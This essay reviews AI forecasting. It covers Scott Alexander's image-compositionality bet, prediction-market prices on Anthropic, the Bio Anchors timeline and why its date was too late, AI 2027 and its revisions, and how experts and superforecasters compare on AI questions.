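Two people who disagree can also write a test for their specific dispute. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most objects but often combined them wrongly. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix the problem. A commenter called Vitor thought the problem was "the very heart of the issue", because he believed these systems lacked an internal model of the world, and he offered to bet.

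Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model available and have it make ten images of each of these scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory, in oils, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert, in digital art, on a llama with a bell on its tail
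- an astronaut in space, in 3D, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral, in pixel art, holding a red basketball

A scene passed if at least one of its ten images was correct in every detail. Alexander would win $100 if three scenes passed, and otherwise he would pay Vitor $100. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any dispute. Ten attempts per scene was generous, since a model that drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time would still have about an even chance of passing.

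Three months later Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three scenes. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had used robots instead. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, had his raters check the images. They accepted only the one with the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball looked more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

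| Date | Model | Scenes passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, corrected to 1 of 5 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

In January 2024 the raters passed nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures. Two of the fox pictures came close, so Surge AI showed them to people and asked for descriptions without revealing the prompt. In one picture they saw a fox floating beside the astronaut rather than in his arms. In the other, someone thought the object meant to be lipstick was a cherry.

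That verdict also settled a question from the 2023 reader contest about whether an image model would win the bet to Chen's satisfaction by the end of the year. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, and Alexander gives a figure of 62% for prediction markets. The answer was No, so Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.81 and the markets 0.38 (lower is better). Some traders were furious with Chen. They had probably paid more attention to how fast the pictures were improving than to how strictly he would read the prompts.

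GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt in June 2025. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander was right about the direction of progress, but his original guess of a few months was far too short. Even by his own count, no model passed three scenes under a fair reading until late 2024.

### Marcus's objection

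In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

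Alexander had himself already reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper in its hands and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected planning and checking to fix the problem. In his view, "real understanding" is pattern-matching at a deeper level, so people and AI differ greatly in degree but not in kind.

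Training on the five prompts can't explain all of the improvement. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave ChatGPT altered versions of Marcus's examples from 2022, and it correctly drew a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. It made many errors when drawing a woman writing left-handed while wearing a watch set to 3:20. Marcus's stage scene tests more than who is holding what, because the model also has to count heads and leave out parts that such objects normally have. The evidence supports a big improvement in compositionality, but not mastery of it.

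Newer models handle harder scenes. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests image models on his blog, showed a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. In June, a fast, cheap Google model drew him a crowded woodland fair but misspelled "Forest Festival" two different ways. These are single pictures, and Marcus's prediction runs for another year.

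### AI questions in contests and markets

Wording has also mattered for other AI questions in the reader contests. Metaculus annulled a 2025 question about an AI placing a Starbucks order. The 2026 contest includes questions on whether the United States will enact an AI safety law or executive order and whether an AI-made song will reach the top 20. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who had not yet read the song question's resolution criteria, said their estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on how much of the work a human was allowed to do.

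In January 2026, Polymarket prices implied that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, probably wouldn't sell shares to the public that year. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Alexander used market prices to judge the damage. He reported in Astral Codex Ten in March that a contract tracking Anthropic's value at its eventual public offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within days. On Polymarket, the chance of a valuation above $500 billion during 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rebounded to 83%. Alexander concluded that the Pentagon's decision would barely hurt the company, partly because it would probably apply only to work on Pentagon contracts even if the courts upheld it.

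The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Polymarket's traders had been right to expect more than $500 billion, but the closing value was more than three times what the contract had implied in March.

Manifold's Stephen Grugett is working on MNX, an exchange where people can bet real money on AI benchmark scores and the price of computing power. He hopes to attract investors who want to hedge. For example, someone whose other investments would lose value if AI progress slowed could bet on a slowdown, accepting a small expected loss in return for less risk.

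### A bet on a normal economy

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the US economy would still be basically normal in three years. He chose economic statistics because terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on 14 February 2029. For example, unemployment could be no higher than 18%, and no official occupational category could have lost half its jobs.

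Alexander declined to bet on that date. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that his median for AGI was the early 2030s, that large economic effects might take a few more years, and that he would make the same bet for 2036.

Traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning on his original terms. A separate Manifold market priced each condition individually, giving an 86% chance that total output would stay within wide limits and a 71% chance that no occupation would lose half its jobs. The LessWrong user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except the one about occupations, because some occupational categories are so small that they could easily shrink by half. Five of the conditions were priced at 86%, 85%, 85%, 78% and 71%. If these were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 34%,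 so the 61% price makes sense only if traders expected the conditions to hold or fail together.

DeBoer's limits were also so wide that he could still win the bet if AI put millions of people out of work. Alexander didn't expect AI's effects to exceed those limits by 2029 either, so the two men would need a later date or narrower limits to have something to bet on.

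## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

Alexander turned down deBoer's bet partly because he didn't expect AGI, or human-level AI, until the early 2030s. In 2020, the Biological Anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a much later median date of about 2053. Alexander considers the report the landmark forecast of its time, but now thinks its date was about twenty years too late.

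### How Bio Anchors works

Training an AI takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³. Cotra estimated how many FLOPs it would take to train AGI and how quickly the supply was growing, then calculated when the supply would be large enough.

Nobody knew how many FLOPs AGI would need, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology and averaged them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The main guesses start from the computing power of a human brain. They differ in how far ahead the AI must be able to plan, from seconds to years, because she assumed that longer plans take more training. Another guess adds up all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

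Cotra measured the supply as effective compute, which is the computation available for training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years to increase by a factor of 10¹². That is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. This calculation simplifies Cotra's model, which spreads its probability over many possible requirements and doesn't hold growth constant, but it shows why the growth rate matters so much. Making the requirement ten times larger adds less than two years, even at the slower rate.

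### Why the date was too late

Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against data from the research group Epoch AI. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and its median forecast was 2043. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030.

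| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI | Cotra and Davidson with only algorithms corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 8.3-fold |
| Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude | 22 | 12 | 13 |

The 2.8 and the last column follow from the other figures by arithmetic. Correcting the algorithms alone removes nine of the ten extra years.

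Cotra had based that input mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, or roughly 1.7-fold progress a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on AGI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any of her other main inputs. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was easy. If she had kept the study's figure, the simplified calculation would have given 18 years instead of 22, so lowering it explains less than half of the error.

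A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected instead that social pressure had fixed a respectable date in advance, and that Cotra would have unconsciously adjusted another input if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been right. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study available and that her other inputs were roughly correct. The commenter answered that when Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of them simply faster algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have produced earlier dates. That is a good point, but it doesn't show that social pressure kept her from choosing that version, and the commenter admitted that the theory is hard to disprove.

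### Should a wrong date count against the method?

Alexander finds the review encouraging, because correcting two inputs turns a bad forecast into one that would have looked prescient. But AGI by his definition hasn't arrived, so the corrected date of 2030 is still unconfirmed and only matches what people in the field believed in early 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had rejected the whole forecasting method. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky didn't trust the biological guesses and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing AI methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. Alexander thinks this argument for an earlier date was basically right, although no new approach has appeared and the existing methods instead improved faster than Cotra expected.

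Yudkowsky's defenders reply that models which reason at length before answering are the kind of change he had in mind. They also think a wrong answer should reduce trust in the method that produced it, however careful the work looks. They argue that averaging several guesses helps only if the process behind them is sound, and they take the guess based on nematodes as a sign that it wasn't. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This defends the date but implies that the other guesses added very little information.

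Reader David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a problem with even the more plausible guesses in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later, but at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, algorithms become about 190 times more efficient in that time. An error of that size would move the simplified date by about four years.

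The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the elaborate model depended on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist picked the wrong input but was right in spirit, and had also noted in passing that the evidence on algorithms was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research later objected that Cotra had used single values for inputs like this one instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast common by 2026. Her overconfidence seems a more serious fault than her median, because she knew which input was weakest but didn't build that doubt into the model.

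### AI 2027

Alexander helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast with much earlier dates. It tells a detailed story in which a company fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race to build AI continues and one in which it slows down. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

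The *AI 2027* authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Eli Lifland, one of them, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Alexander put the chance of events moving that fast at only about 20%.

The main technical criticism of *AI 2027* concerned how it projected time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at a minute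 or a day. A physicist who blogs as titotal argued in 2025 that this curve had little support in the data and largely determined the model's result. Lifland accepted some of the corrections and revised the model.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that extrapolating the trend in time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up and nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

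Events have so far moved somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 story. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the story's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Revenue has grown faster than in the story. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the story had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by then.

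*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. He estimated that time horizons double every four months, so that change alone brought his median forward by about six months.

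A much bigger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to so much acceleration by November. The forecasters don't know why the model was so far off, so the new dates also warrant caution. However, several simpler extrapolations also point to 2027 or 2028.

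Critics accept much of METR's evidence but doubt that faster AI research will soon lead to superintelligence. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research is little evidence that AI will master other fields, where gathering data may take longer. He also thinks that some of the acceleration probably came from more computation for experiments. Davidson, whose model Crox had corrected, now expects AI research to be fully automated much sooner than he used to. But in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he says a shortage of computation could still prevent progress from accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

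### Alexander's dates

In June 2026, Alexander listed his forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* and invited readers to submit theirs. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These probabilities are conditional on there being no international pause or nuclear war.

Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough for most such jobs, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. It still gets confused, makes things up and struggles to act independently for long, but longer time horizons suggest these faults are shrinking. AGI could come earlier if AI speeds up AI research. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows what happens when research talent far exceeds the computation available to it.

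AGI could come later if progress gets harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data, or if AI can't learn continuously on the job. He also expects computation to become scarcer around 2028, which might slow the discovery of better algorithms. He gives some probability to dates after 2045 mostly because he could be wrong about everything, and because he respects intelligent people, such as Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to develop like a normal technology.

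Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031, three years before his median. It makes more sense to read 2031 as the date in the story he finds most natural than as his most probable year. The most probable year can fall before the median when there is a limit to how early AGI can arrive but a long tail of late dates, but his numbers don't quite fit this explanation. If "by 2027" includes the whole of that year, he put 25% on about the next eighteen months and another 25% on the seven years from 2028 to 2034. Spreading the first 25% evenly gives 2027 about 17%, and 2031 would need about two-thirds of the probability for those seven years to match it.

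A reader of Astral Codex Ten challenged Alexander to back his 25% chance of AGI by 2027 with a bet that employment in knowledge work would soon begin to fall. That bet would test a different forecast. Alexander expects a delay between AI being able to do these jobs and doing them, so he could lose the bet even if AGI arrived by 2027. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within three years of AGI, and 50% within ten. If the two forecasts are independent, there is about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI is doing half of knowledge work within three years after that.

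Alexander wrote in June that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Lifland has since moved to 2027 along with the rest of the team, so Alexander's June numbers have lost some of their original support. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's findings, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
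|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

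The forecasts of Alexander and the AI Futures Project differ more than they appear to, because beating top experts at virtually everything is much harder than doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander's median estimate is that AI smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields will arrive four years after AGI.

### Experts, superforecasters and the treaty

Alexander's forecasts about a pause in AI development are much further from those of the AI forecasters he tested. He gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI forecasters gave 1% and 2.2% to a cryptographically verified slowdown treaty between the two countries.

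The questions differ in that Alexander's pause has to satisfy both governments and most of the AI safety community, but doesn't have to use cryptography. It could also be a long way off, because he thinks there's an even chance that the point of no return will come more than ten years after AGI. Still, these differences would have to explain a gap of at least eighteenfold.

He doubted that AI forecasters are good at such questions. He also argued in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts, a group in which he includes many rationalists and safety advocates, have predicted AI better than superforecasters have. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his views.

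There is good evidence that superforecasters underestimate AI. In November, Alexander wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had given a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, during 2026. In September, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it.

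The experts' advantage depends on the question and on who counts as an expert. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* covers a tournament in which superforecasters put spending on the largest AI training run at $35 million, while experts said $60 million, which matched Epoch's estimate. But both groups were far too low on how fast that spending would grow. Superforecasters expected 6–11% a year and experts 6–20%, while Epoch's range was 34–91%. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander wrote that "Nobody predicted the AI revolution, except for the 352 experts" who answered a survey in 2016. Yet in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Alexander's claim works better for the people in his own circle who expected fast progress, but they are easy to pick out after the fact.

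A treaty depends on politics as well as technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people known for good AI forecasts earned that reputation on technical questions and have a worse record on politics and geopolitics. Most of the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, but most of the political ones didn't. Even if AI forecasters underestimate how fast AI is improving, it isn't clear which way that would bias their treaty forecasts. Faster progress could frighten governments into negotiating, but it would also leave them less time.

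Alexander's 40% depends heavily on governments becoming frightened. He gives only a 15% chance that talks would produce a good pause if the United States approached China now. He also gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, there will be a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the September 11 attacks did. If the chance of a pause is 20% without a warning shot, it would have to be 60% with one to average 40%. He may be right about how governments would react, but the experts' record on AI capabilities is little evidence for that number.
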